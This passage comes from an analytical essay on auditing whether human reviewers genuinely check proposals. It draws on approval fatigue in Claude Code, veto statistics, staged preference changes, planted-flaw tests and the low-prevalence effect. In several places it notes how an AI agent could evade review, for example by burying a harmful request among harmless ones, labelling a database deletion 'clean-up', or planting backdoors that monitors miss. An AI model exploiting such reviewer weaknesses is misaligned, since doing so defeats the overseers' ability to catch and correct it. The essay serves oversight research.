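So far we have treated c as a fixed property of the reviewer, but it may fall as the number of requests grows. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention.

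Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported that paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The testers also had no work of their own at risk, so people guarding their own files may do better, though they would probably still tire somewhat.

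The same article also reports approval and rejection rates, which are weaker evidence than they look. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this to suggest that many of them click without reading. But the article also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 3% of commands are objectionable, users who refuse 3% may be catching every one. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, which Anthropic reads as a sign of closer scrutiny, but plans may also be wrong more often than commands are. A rejection rate is r × c, and we can't tell from either figure which of the two has changed.

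If reviewers tire, asking for more approvals can make an organisation less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who judges perfectly until she reaches her capacity. After that, each further item lowers her reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 items, sending her all 125 actions in the test set let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending her only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though some dangerous actions then skipped review.

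Turan assumed this rate of decline and didn't measure it in people, so the exact percentages mean little, but any similar assumption would give a result in the same direction. Such a decline also lets a proposer slip something past a reviewer by hiding it among dozens of harmless requests.

### When it makes sense to read less

The main objection to judging a manager by her reading time is that she has less reason to read when her staff are good. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal investigates less when the agent's interests are closer to her own, and the same reasoning applies when staff have learned what she will refuse.

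Suppose a manager takes six minutes to read each request. If one request in five is objectionable, she finds one every half hour on average. If only two in a thousand are, she works for 50 hours to find each one. Her company might well prefer that she spend those 50 hours on something else, unless a single bad request could do great damage. We'd therefore expect a short average reading time both from a careless manager and from a sensible one whose staff anticipate her objections well.

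This argument partly undermines itself, because the requests may be good only as long as her staff think she reads them. She can avoid this problem by reading a small random sample, or by relying on other people to tell her when something is wrong.

Relying on other people to report problems is what McCubbins and Schwartz called "fire alarm" oversight, in contrast to "police patrols". They explained in 1984 why a legislature might prefer it. Most of what members of Congress examine on patrol is harmless, and they miss many actions that hurt somebody. To set up fire alarms, Congress may require an agency to announce its plans, let the public comment on them, and allow those affected to sue or to complain to their representative. Congress then spends time only on matters that someone objects to. The people who complain bear much of the burden, and members can take credit for helping them.

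If a manager works this way, the auditor should examine how well complaints work as a check, instead of how long she spends on each item. He needs to know whether the people a bad request would hurt can find out about it, whether complaining is worth their trouble, and what she does when they complain.

Cigna did at least notify each patient by letter, but it estimated in an internal document that only 5% would appeal a PXDX denial. At that rate, patients would appeal 15,000 of 300,000 denials and leave 285,000 unchallenged. Some patients who didn't appeal paid the bill. ProPublica followed one who did appeal, a physician named Nick van Terheyden. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he was short of vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had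 been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

A congressional committee looked at appeals in a different part of Cigna's business, its Medicare Advantage plans for older people. ProPublica reported that these patients appealed against about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can't conclude that 80% of all the refusals were wrong. Still, when few refusals are appealed and most appeals succeed, the absence of an appeal is weak evidence that a refusal was right.

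Fire alarms also fail when nothing visible goes wrong. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study readily spotted faulty code when a check failed, but missed most of the defects that passed it. A failed check may also have made them more attentive for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only weak evidence that the effect fades quickly.

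### Approving more and interrupting more

Some people who use AI agents approve actions without reading them but still monitor the agent. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code. As users gained experience, they more often let the agent proceed without asking about each step. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that interruptions were more common during complex tasks and when something seemed unusual.

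These experienced users stop the agent in one turn out of eleven, so they are probably paying some attention. The obvious interpretation is that they have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble. An auditor who measured only time per approval would give them a score of zero, and would find no refusals on their record.

There are less flattering explanations for the change. Users who have switched off the approval prompts can no longer refuse a step, so interruptions may have replaced refusals. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which goes wrong more often. The Greek Courier includes Anthropic's caution that the default settings require manual approval, so part of the change may come from people adjusting the product to suit themselves. An interruption shows that the user disliked what she saw, but she may have missed the most dangerous thing the agent did.

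Time per item also leaves out work that people do before there is anything to approve. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits on the agent in advance, planned the work with it, watched it while it ran and reviewed the results. A developer who spends an hour on the plan may need only a minute to review the final code. But some of them treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and the silent defects in the other study were the kind that such tests don't catch.

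### Time that rises with the stakes

An average time is hard to interpret, so the auditor can look at how the reviewer divides time among the items. Suppose two managers each review 100 requests and average 60 seconds per request. Ninety of the requests are for routine supplies, and ten are for large or unfamiliar contracts that nobody could read in less than five minutes.

| | 90 routine requests | 10 large or unfamiliar contracts | Average |
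|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | 60 seconds each | 60 seconds each | 60 seconds |
| Second manager | 20 seconds each | 7 minutes each | 60 seconds |

The first manager can't have read the contracts, but the second could have, and she seems to know where her attention is most useful. We would also expect her pattern from someone who reads less because she trusts her staff on ordinary matters. Disengagement explains it less well, since a reviewer who had stopped reading would have no reason to slow down for the contracts.

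Important requests tend to be longer. If the contracts have twenty times as many pages as the supply forms, the reviewer could spend 21 times as long on them and still be skimming both. The auditor should therefore compare time per page, or compare a routine contract with an unfamiliar one of about the same length. He should also decide for himself which requests were important before he looks at the times. If he relies on how staff labelled them, an agent can determine how much attention the deletion of a customer database gets by describing it as "clean-up".

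Even with these precautions, the second manager's pattern is reassuring only about requests that look dangerous. In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews, people said they checked more when a task mattered and less when the agent had been doing well. That is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it leaves a routine-looking request with a serious fault almost unexamined. So time that rises with stakes and novelty is better evidence of engagement than a high average, but it can't show that the manager would catch everything she cares about. An auditor learns more from a flat pattern, particularly if the times on the most important requests fail the capacity check.

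### Regulators and time targets

Regulators have treated short review times as grounds for doubting that a review took place, much as in the capacity check. California requires insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and Dave Jones, the state's former insurance commissioner, told ProPublica it was hard to imagine that a review lasting seconds could comply. Maryland's insurance regulator said doctors would have difficulty meeting its rules if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output. The Hospitalist reports that patients have since sued Cigna in California over the same practice.

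Data protection authorities face a similar problem, because the law often gives people extra rights when a machine alone makes a decision about them. Under the UK Information Commissioner's guidance on AI, a decision may count as solely automated if human reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because a careful reviewer would also routinely agree with a very accurate system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argued in a 2025 paper that common assumptions about how well people monitor automated decisions are too optimistic.

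A company might respond by setting a minimum review time, such as keeping the "approve" button grey for 60 seconds. The engineer with 400 actions a day would then need almost seven hours to approve them all, so she would probably open several at once and do something else while the timers ran. Her log would pass the capacity check even though she had read no more than before. Looking for signs of activity wouldn't solve this, because a reviewer who is reading may type as little as one who has left her desk. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people typed nothing for 62% of the time when they fixed a silent defect and 43% when they didn't, presumably because they were reading and thinking.

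Targets can also push reviewers to spend less time per item. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their PXDX cases, which gave them little incentive to open a file.

A target for refusals would be even worse. If a company expected the manager to reject 5% of 1,000 requests and only two were objectionable, at least 48 of her 50 rejections would be mistakes. Her staff would learn that making good requests doesn't protect them from rejection.

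An answer about a request's contents is harder to fake than time spent on it. The company could occasionally pick a request the manager has just approved, hide it, and ask her what it was for, what it cost and what would have happened if she had refused. She won't know in advance which requests will come up, so the easiest way to prepare is to read them. A good answer still wouldn't show that she would have spotted a fault, which an auditor can test only by planting one.

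## What happens when the principal's preferences change without warning?

When a manager changes her mind, staff who haven't heard will keep sending requests that suited her last week but that she now objects to. An auditor can therefore sometimes learn whether she would reject a faulty request without planting one.

Suppose 30 of every 100 requests in a manager's department are for next-day delivery, and she has always paid for it. Then her boss privately warns her that costs must fall, and she decides that ordinary post will do. If she tells her staff, the auditor can see whether they stop asking for next-day delivery. This announced change tests whether the proposers respond to the principal. If she keeps the decision to herself, her staff will go on asking, and the auditor can see whether she refuses. This unannounced change tests whether the principal enforces what she wants. An auditor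 who runs only the announced test can easily believe that it has answered both questions.

### Staff can obey an announcement that nobody enforces

A manager emails her staff on Monday about the cost of next-day delivery, and only one of the next 100 requests asks for it. She has control in the sense that her preferences have changed what her staff submit. But the requests would probably have looked the same if she had sent the email and then set the software to approve everything. Her staff may want to please her, or may agree about costs now that someone has raised them. They may also fear a refusal, even if she stopped reading requests months ago.

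The vetoes that follow don't help much. If one request in 100 is still objectionable on average, the chance of no vetoes in 100 requests is about 40% when the principal catches 90% of objectionable requests, and about 99% when she catches 0.9% of them. After 100 requests without a veto, an auditor who started out undecided would favor the view that the principal doesn't read requests by odds of about 2.4 to 1, even though her staff did exactly as she asked.

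An observer learns more if the principal's staff ignore the email about next-day delivery. If 30 requests in 100 still ask for it a month later, the staff aren't adjusting to her on this point, however rarely she has refused requests before. If she signs all 30, her staff have probably noticed that she doesn't read them. If she refuses 27 of them every month, her staff may have so little to lose from a refusal that they ask anyway.

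### The burst of vetoes

Now suppose she told nobody, so that 30 of the next 100 requests are objectionable by her new standard. With a catch probability of 0.9, she should issue

100 × 0.30 × 0.9 = 27 vetoes

and with a catch probability of 0.009, she should issue

100 × 0.30 × 0.009 = 0.27 vetoes.

The attentive manager would usually issue between 24 and 30 vetoes and would almost never issue none. The inattentive manager would issue none about 76% of the time. A single veto isn't reassuring, because an attentive manager should have found far more to veto.

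In a settled year, these two managers could have identical veto counts. An unannounced change can distinguish them because it raises r for a reason unrelated to how closely anyone reads. The auditor also knows the new standard, so he can count the objectionable requests himself and estimate c directly. If she vetoed 10 of the 30, his best estimate of c is one third, though with so few cases anything from about 17% to 53% is plausible.

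This arithmetic applies only if she makes 30 separate decisions. If all 30 requests are copies of one form for the same weekly parcel, she will probably catch all of them or none. An attentive manager would then miss all 30 one time in ten, so finding no vetoes would be much weaker evidence against her.

What happens next depends on whether her staff learn from the refusals. Under anticipatory control, they tell their colleagues about the refusals, the requests change, and vetoes become rare again. The table shows the expected number of vetoes if the share of objectionable requests falls from 30% to 10%, then 3%, then 1% as staff learn.

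| | First 100 requests | Second 100 | Third 100 | Fourth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory control | 27 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Shared preferences until the change, and she reads | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Nobody really reviews, whatever staff believe | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Staff in the middle row used to agree with her about delivery but no longer do, and they care more about fast parcels than about refusals. Most people in that position would eventually learn, so their vetoes would fade too. A burst of vetoes that fades is therefore good evidence that she enforces her preferences and that her staff now respond to them. It doesn't prove that fear of a veto explains last year's clean record, because the staff may have agreed with her then.

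The bottom row covers both a disengaged manager and one whose staff still fear a review that has lapsed, because neither manager would correct her staff. A captured manager's preferences may no longer change on their own, so there may be no change to study.

### Seven agencies under Carter and Reagan

A principal's preferences can change because a court ruling makes a familiar contract illegal, an accident turns a manager against a supplier, or a new person takes over the manager's job. Researchers can easily date a change of office-holder, but it is seldom much of a surprise.

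In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Wood and Waterman (1991) tracked the output of seven US agencies from late in Jimmy Carter's presidency to early in Ronald Reagan's. They looked at whether it changed when politicians used appointments, budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and administrative reorganisations.

Tracking output over time can help separate a new director's effect from an existing trend, which a comparison of two averages can hide. Suppose an agency inspected an average of 80 factories a month before a new director arrived and 50 a month afterwards. If inspections held steady at 80 and then dropped soon after she took over, she looks responsible. If they had already been falling by two a month for years, she may have changed nothing.

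Wood and Waterman found that all seven agencies responded. Appointments were the most important tool, ahead of budgets, legislation, congressional signals and reorganisations. This evidence is broader than the FTC study's and is hard to reconcile with the idea that agencies ignore elected politicians.

Reagan's arrival is still closer to an announced test than an unannounced one. He had campaigned against government regulation and won the election eleven weeks before he took office, so officials could tell what he wanted without a string of vetoes. Their responses are evidence that proposers adjust, but not that anyone in the White House or Congress was examining their work.

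The importance of appointments also makes fear of a veto a less obvious explanation. A president who appoints a like-minded director has replaced the proposer, so he may now get proposals he likes because the director shares his preferences. For the agency's staff, though, the director is a new principal who may read everything they write. Output could change in the same way in either case. Because the president and Congress share the power of appointment, the importance of appointments also doesn't show which of them the agencies were following.

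The political scientists Acs and Cameron studied whether agencies avoid review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews many of the rules agencies draft. They found no evidence of avoidance. They did find some evidence that agencies produced fewer minor rules under the Bush administration, but the cause appeared to be the people it had appointed to the agencies. An auditor who saw proposals fall under a new president could easily be wrong to credit the reviewers.

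The seven agencies also provide less evidence than seven separate experiments would, because they all went through the same change of president and the same U.S. recession, which covered much of 1981 and 1982. A recession can reduce the number of factories to inspect or firms to sue, regardless of the president's preferences.

According to *Testing the theoretical determinants of political control*, Wood and Waterman considered it settled that elected institutions can control agencies, and wanted researchers to study what helps or limits that control. Progress was slow afterwards, probably because the question requires so much data, including data on each agency's expertise, outside support and control over its own budget. An auditor faces a smaller version of this problem, because a department with powerful allies elsewhere in the company may be slow to change its requests even if the manager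 reads every one.

### Old work, leaks and coincidences

Requests take time to prepare, so some that arrive after the manager's preferences change will reflect what she used to want. If each one takes six weeks, her staff have six weeks' worth under way when she changes her mind. They may submit some of these unchanged even after she announces the change, because rewriting them takes a lot of work. Staff who are paying close attention can then look unresponsive, as the FTC may have after its Senate subcommittee turned over in 1977.

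The auditor can reduce this problem by sorting requests by the date work on them began. Requests begun after the announcement show whether staff are responding to it. Many of those begun earlier are now objectionable, so the manager's treatment of them shows whether she is reading what she receives.

Staff may also withdraw old work before anyone rejects it, which a count of formal vetoes would miss. *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (O'Connell, 2008) cites a proposed federal rule on drivers' on-duty time. The Federal Highway Administration proposed it on 19 August 1992, eleven weeks before a presidential election, and withdrew it on 3 February 1993, two weeks after Bill Clinton took office. The timing suggests that the new administration influenced the withdrawal, but the withdrawal notice mentioned 67,922 comments and petition signatures, and opposition on that scale might have stopped the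 rule under any president.

A comparison group helps separate a new principal's influence from other events. O'Connell describes a memorandum that bound some agencies but only asked independent ones, such as the Federal Communications Commission, to comply voluntarily. If both kinds of agency slowed down equally after such an order, the cause might be a recession or some other shared event. If only the agencies bound by the order slowed down, the order would be a better explanation. The comparison would be imperfect because some independent agencies might choose to comply. The memorandum also exempted emergencies and legal deadlines, so even agencies that followed it faithfully should have continued work on some rules.

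Leaks cause the opposite problem to delays. Suppose the manager's assistant overhears the conversation about delivery costs, and staff change 28 of their 30 requests before submitting them. Only two objectionable requests now arrive, so an attentive manager can expect to issue 1.8 vetoes instead of 27. An auditor who still assumed that 30 had arrived would accuse her of not reading them, so he should count only the objectionable requests that reached her. Staff who rewrite their requests within hours of a private conversation are also clearly tracking her preferences, although she may not be monitoring what they do.

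Even a well-run test rests on very few events. A manager may change her mind about something important only once a year, and that occasion might be atypical, for example because she was ill that week. Thirty requests give a decent estimate of c for that occasion, but the auditor needs several occasions, or several managers, before he can say much about normal behavior.

### AI agents that adapt after one refusal

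AI agents can share a lesson immediately, whereas a department of people may need weeks to absorb a change. Suppose a hundred agents read the same instruction file, and one of them adds "no next-day delivery" after the manager first refuses its request. All later requests then comply. An attentive manager therefore issues one veto instead of the 27 that the earlier calculation predicted, but an inattentive manager might also issue one by chance.

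The auditor should therefore count how many objectionable requests the principal approved before her first refusal. If her catch probability is 0.9, she refuses the first such request nine times out of ten. If it is 0.009, she approves about 110 on average before refusing one. The count is useful no matter how quickly the agents learn, because it ends at the first refusal, and they learn from that refusal.

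How quickly agents learn of such a change depends partly on what they keep from earlier work. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that agents with access to past experience could reuse what they had learned about the software around them instead of rediscovering it for each task. Those lessons concerned technical procedures, so they are only indirect evidence of how agents would learn from refusals. The paper also warns that these agents may skip checks that a new task requires. An agent that remembers a year of approvals for next-day delivery may be slower to find out that the manager has changed her mind.

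*Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) lists changes in users' tasks, preferences and expertise among five kinds of change that personal agents face. It raises the question of whether outdated memories alter what agents do, and notes that existing tests do not show how an agent's history with a user affects its response to a change.

Some recent experiments change an agent's instructions in the middle of a task. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. About 60% of the way through, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or dropped a detail. The researchers also ran the same tasks without the new message, and judged both sets of runs by what the user finally wanted. This comparison isolates the effect of the new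 message better than a change of president isolates the effect of new preferences, because no recession or new director arrives at the same time.

When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models tested, completed 91 of the 165 tasks if it received a message about the change and 22 if it didn't. Across the models, most of the successful adaptation came within about ten actions. The agents therefore responded to the messages, but even the best model failed almost half the time after receiving one. Stronger models released since then may do better.

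*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested conversational agents on customer-service tasks in which the customer's goal changed partway through. An agent counted as having recovered from a change if it acknowledged the new goal and didn't pass the customer to a human, whether or not it achieved the goal. On a set of airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. But Claude's overall task score was higher than GPT-4o's, at 69.9% compared with 59.5%. So if an agent replies "understood, ordinary post from now on", an auditor should still check its next orders.

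In both experiments, the simulated user generally told the agent about the change, and neither experiment tested a reviewer. They provide evidence about how agents respond to new instructions, but not about whether a person would notice if an agent kept following the old ones.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) comes closer to testing an unannounced change. Its experiments changed seven models' computer environment without telling them, so that a previously successful method stopped working. The models consistently did worse, and telling them about the change recovered a substantial part of the loss. What the user wanted stayed the same, so the results may not apply to a reviewer who changes her mind. They are still a reason not to rely on an agent to work out an undisclosed change by itself.

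### The cost of staging a change

An auditor who doesn't want to wait for a real change could fake one. He might ask the manager's boss to tell her, falsely, that the company no longer pays for next-day delivery. If she is reading the requests, she will refuse about 27 that the company would have approved. At $200 for each late parcel, the test costs $5,400. Her staff will also be annoyed, and once they learn that the change was false, they may take the next real one less seriously, which would weaken the anticipation the auditor was trying to measure.

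Telling the manager about the plan avoids deceiving her, but she will then read carefully that week. The test would show what she can catch when she knows someone is checking, while the auditor wants to know what she catches on an ordinary Friday. The objections are even stronger in government, because companies and citizens plan around announced policies. A test system for AI agents avoids the late parcels, but it still takes up the human reviewer's time, and she may behave differently if she knows the orders aren't real.

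It is usually easier to use a genuine change and announce it in two steps. The company could tell managers on Monday that next-day delivery has ended, and tell staff on Thursday. Requests that arrive in between show whether managers enforce the new policy, and requests begun after Thursday show whether staff respond to it. If a manager refuses 27 requests in those three days and each takes 20 minutes to redo, her staff spend nine extra hours because of the delay. Some managers will mention the change early, so the company could also tell staff in a few randomly chosen departments on Monday, for comparison.

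Together, the two steps can distinguish cases that have similar veto counts. If the manager refuses requests that fit her old preferences and her staff then adapt, she is enforcing her preferences and they are responding. If she refuses nothing but her staff adapt on Thursday, they are obeying someone who isn't checking. If she refuses nothing and they don't adapt either, they have probably worked out that she doesn't read their requests.

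The test probably overstates how closely she checks requests, though, because she has just heard about delivery costs and will be looking for this fault. She may refuse every request for next-day delivery and still sign one with an inflated price, even though she has objected to inflated prices for years.

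## Would the principal reject a bad proposal if one arrived?

To find out how the manager handles faults she isn't already looking for, the auditor can write a request he knows she would object to, submit it on an ordinary Friday, and see whether she signs it. Planted proposals like this let him measure c, her chance of catching a bad request, without waiting for her staff to send one.

### How to plant a request

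The auditor first chooses which faults to plant, because c may be high for one kind and close to zero for another. The manager can see from the form that a hotel bill doesn't add up, but she has to know the market to notice that a laptop costs twice the market price. He should plant both kinds, include some harder cases, and check her dated positions to confirm that she would object to each one.

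The request then has to look like all the others. It should come from a real employee's account, be about as long as usual, and pass through the accounts department if requests normally do. If accounts calls the manager to question the price and she refuses the request, that counts as catching it, because the company cares whether her department stops bad requests, however it does so.

Somebody also has to stop the test request after the principal signs it and before the company spends any money. The auditor should try the block on a harmless request first. If he plants a security hole in an AI agent's code and the block fails, he causes the kind of harm the principal is supposed to prevent.

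He should also submit some sound requests of the same kinds and count how many she refuses. Without them, a manager who refused everything would get a perfect score.

Finally, he should tell as few people as possible how she did. If an employee who lent his account for the test later hears that she approved a $4,000 chair, he learns what he can get away with himself.

### What 20 planted requests can show

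If she signs all 20 planted requests, she may still catch a few bad ones in the long run, since someone who catches 5% of them would miss 20 in a row about 36% of the time. Someone who catches 14% would miss all 20 only about one time in twenty, so 14% is the 95% upper bound for c. If she catches 18 of the 20, the 95% interval for c runs from about 68% to 99%. Twenty requests are therefore enough to distinguish a manager who reads them from one who doesn't, but not a good reviewer from an excellent one.

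Extreme cases can be told apart with fewer planted requests. Two managers can have the same veto count every year even if one catches 90% of bad requests and the other catches 0.9%. The first would miss three planted bad requests in a row only one time in a thousand, while the second would miss all three 97% of the time.

The result also makes the ordinary veto count useful. Since v = r × c, zero vetoes in 1,000 requests and a c of at least 68% suggest that fewer than about 0.44% of her staff's requests are objectionable. This limit is rough because it combines two uncertain estimates. If she signed all 20 planted requests, c could be zero, and the absence of vetoes would put no limit on r.

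These calculations assume 20 separate decisions about faults that resemble the real ones. If all 20 tested the same fault, the results would mostly show whether she recognizes that fault.

### Fake weapons and real tumours

Pistillo and colleagues point out that US regulators already require tests like this in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray images that airport screeners watch, and measures how often the screeners spot them. Because the weapons are only images, nobody has to remove anything from a bag afterwards.

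Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside those of real patients or face sanctions. The organisers know the correct results but don't disclose them, so staff can't copy the answers. But if staff can tell which sample is the test, they may take more care over it than over a patient's.

Pistillo and colleagues give no catch rates for either programme, but a hospital study shows what such a test can measure. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. They invented patient names and record numbers and kept the results out of the official records. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file a final abnormal report. None of the 14 radiologists reported noticing that a planted case was out of place.

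The radiologists caught 35 of the 50 cancers, or 70% (95% interval roughly 55% to 82%), and flagged 20% of the healthy cases as abnormal. The 70% rate isn't an estimate for ordinary patients, because the researchers chose cases of varying difficulty, including some cancers that an earlier reader had missed.

Each radiologist saw only about eight planted cases, so the study measured the whole practice and couldn't grade individuals. An auditor who spreads twenty planted requests among 14 managers has the same problem, because the results might show that the company's review works on average even if one manager approves every request.

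### Planted flaws at AI companies

Apollo Research has planted failures in records of real agent work to see what automatic reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. According to Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, nobody had published a comparable test by November 2026 of the people who review AI agents' work at the companies that build them, including those who handle what the automatic reviewers pass on. OpenAI lists reliability standards for this last group as future work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also found it unclear how often errors introduced by AI escape human review.

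Pistillo and colleagues propose two measures. The first is the share of planted flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, that get past both the automatic monitors and the people. The second is the share of deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents that people override when the decision is one the company reserves for them, such as whether to deploy a model.

The measure that combines monitors and people could easily lead a company to blame the wrong one. In the earlier example, monitors, a filter and a reviewer together caught 36% of bad records, but the reviewer was responsible for only about one miss in seven. Unless the company records which stage missed each flaw, it may retrain the reviewer when it should fix the filter. It would also have to spread out a large test, because if 450 planted flaws reached the reviewer, she would need nine weeks to read them at Anthropic's rate of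 about 50 a week.

Measuring overrides comes closer to what the auditor wants to know, but important decisions are rare. A company could hardly plant 20 flawed proposals to release a model in one year without its executives noticing. If it planted three and the executives overrode two, the 95% interval for c would run from about 9% to 99%.

An easier test uses the errors the machine already makes. Ghanem (2026) proposes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* comparing how often a reviewer overrides a machine with how often the machine is wrong. If independent checks show that 3% of an agent's changes are faulty, 1,000 changes should include about 30 faulty ones. A reviewer who overrode six of the 1,000 caught at most about 20% of the faulty ones.

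Ghanem adds that a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing, but this is too strict for a short record. If one change in a thousand is faulty, a perfect reviewer who has seen 200 changes would have an 82% chance of finding nothing to override. An override rate equal to the machine's error rate can mislead too, since someone who overrode 30 sound changes and approved all 30 faulty ones would produce the same match. The auditor therefore has to check which changes the reviewer overrode.

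A reviewer may also miss the machine's own faults more often than faults from elsewhere, particularly if she reads its verdict before forming her own. Ghanem suggests dividing one miss rate by the other:

ρ = miss rate on the machine's own faults ÷ miss rate on independently planted faults

If the principal misses 40% of the agent's faults and 10% of the planted ones, ρ, the ratio of the two miss rates, is 4, and a test using only planted faults would greatly overstate her ability to catch the agent's. Ghanem hypothesizes that ρ rises when people see the machine's verdict first, but he ran no experiment.

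### People miss more when there is less to find

In a department with strong anticipatory control, bad requests are rare, which may make them harder to catch. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

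Other studies have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found about 58% of targets when targets appeared in half the trials and 40% when they appeared in a tenth.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from missing rare targets. Nine months after the hospital test ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 planted cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. Evans and colleagues found that they missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic. At least one of the six found each of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and seven were found by all six. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference, though one would expect them to try harder for patients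 they believed were real.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from everything else when targets were rare. People did want more evidence before reporting a target, so they missed more. The average shift in how much evidence they wanted was large, but smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which may mean that journals published mainly the striking results. More than half of the eligible comparisons were left out because they lacked the necessary data.

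In most of these experiments, targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time, whereas perhaps only 0.2% of a careful department's requests are objectionable. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied much rarer targets over millions of trials. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for 78 illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a manager who often catches first-class tickets may still miss a kind of fraud that comes up once in ten years.

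Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of the misses to hasty answers, which people correct if given the chance. If that also holds for approvals, giving the manager ten minutes to withdraw a signature might help. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes the misses mainly to wandering attention. A chance to withdraw the signature wouldn't do much for a manager whose mind had wandered during the review.

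### Could good anticipation undermine itself?

Suppose a manager catches 90% of bad requests. Her staff learn what she refuses and stop asking for it, and after a few quiet years she would catch only 70%. A member of staff values a first-class seat at $500 and thinks a refusal would cost him $200 in embarrassment. When she catches 90%, he can expect to lose $130 by asking:

0.1 × $500 − 0.9 × $200 = −$130

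The success of her review has weakened it. At 70% he can expect to gain $10 by asking, so he asks once he realises how much she misses.

If a refusal cost him $1,500, he would expect to lose $900 by asking even if she refused only 70% of bad requests, so her control would survive. The decline may also correct itself, because as more people ask for first-class seats, bad requests become common again and she should get better at noticing them. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the low-prevalence effect is most dangerous where a refusal does the proposer little harm, as with an AI agent that can resubmit a rejected change within seconds.

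### Do readers behave like searchers?

The experiments on rare targets mostly asked people to find things in pictures. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) used short written proposals and found something close to the opposite. In that study, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 experiments, each described in about 25 words. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would really make them itch.

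At first a third of the proposals were clearly unethical. For half the students, that share then fell in stages to about 4%, and those students began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals. The other students, who kept seeing the same mix, didn't change their standards.

Feedback may explain part of the difference. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect when experimenters told people after each answer whether they were right. In some related tasks without feedback, people widened their idea of what counted as a target, as Levari's students did. A manager rarely finds out whether she should have refused a request, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate how many bad requests she would miss.

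The tasks also differ. The students could see everything objectionable in one sentence and only had to decide whether they minded. Finding one bad clause in a 40-page contract is more like finding a tool in a noisy picture. A manager whose staff seldom send bad requests might therefore become stricter about borderline conference requests and miss more bad clauses in long contracts. This is a guess, but the auditor could test it by planting both kinds of request.

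If she does become fussier, she will veto a larger share of requests than she would have under her original standard. The auditor would need dated records of her positions to notice the change.

There is little direct evidence about rare faults in long documents or code. The 36-person coding study doesn't provide any, because silent defects were common in it. A third of the tasks contained one, and people still missed most of these defects. Levari's result also needs more replication. In a comment on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that seeks collaborators to repeat the work, a researcher reported that his student had failed to reproduce one of the experiments online. People judged the colour of dots in that experiment, so the failure is only weak evidence against the result holding for proposals.

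### Out of practice

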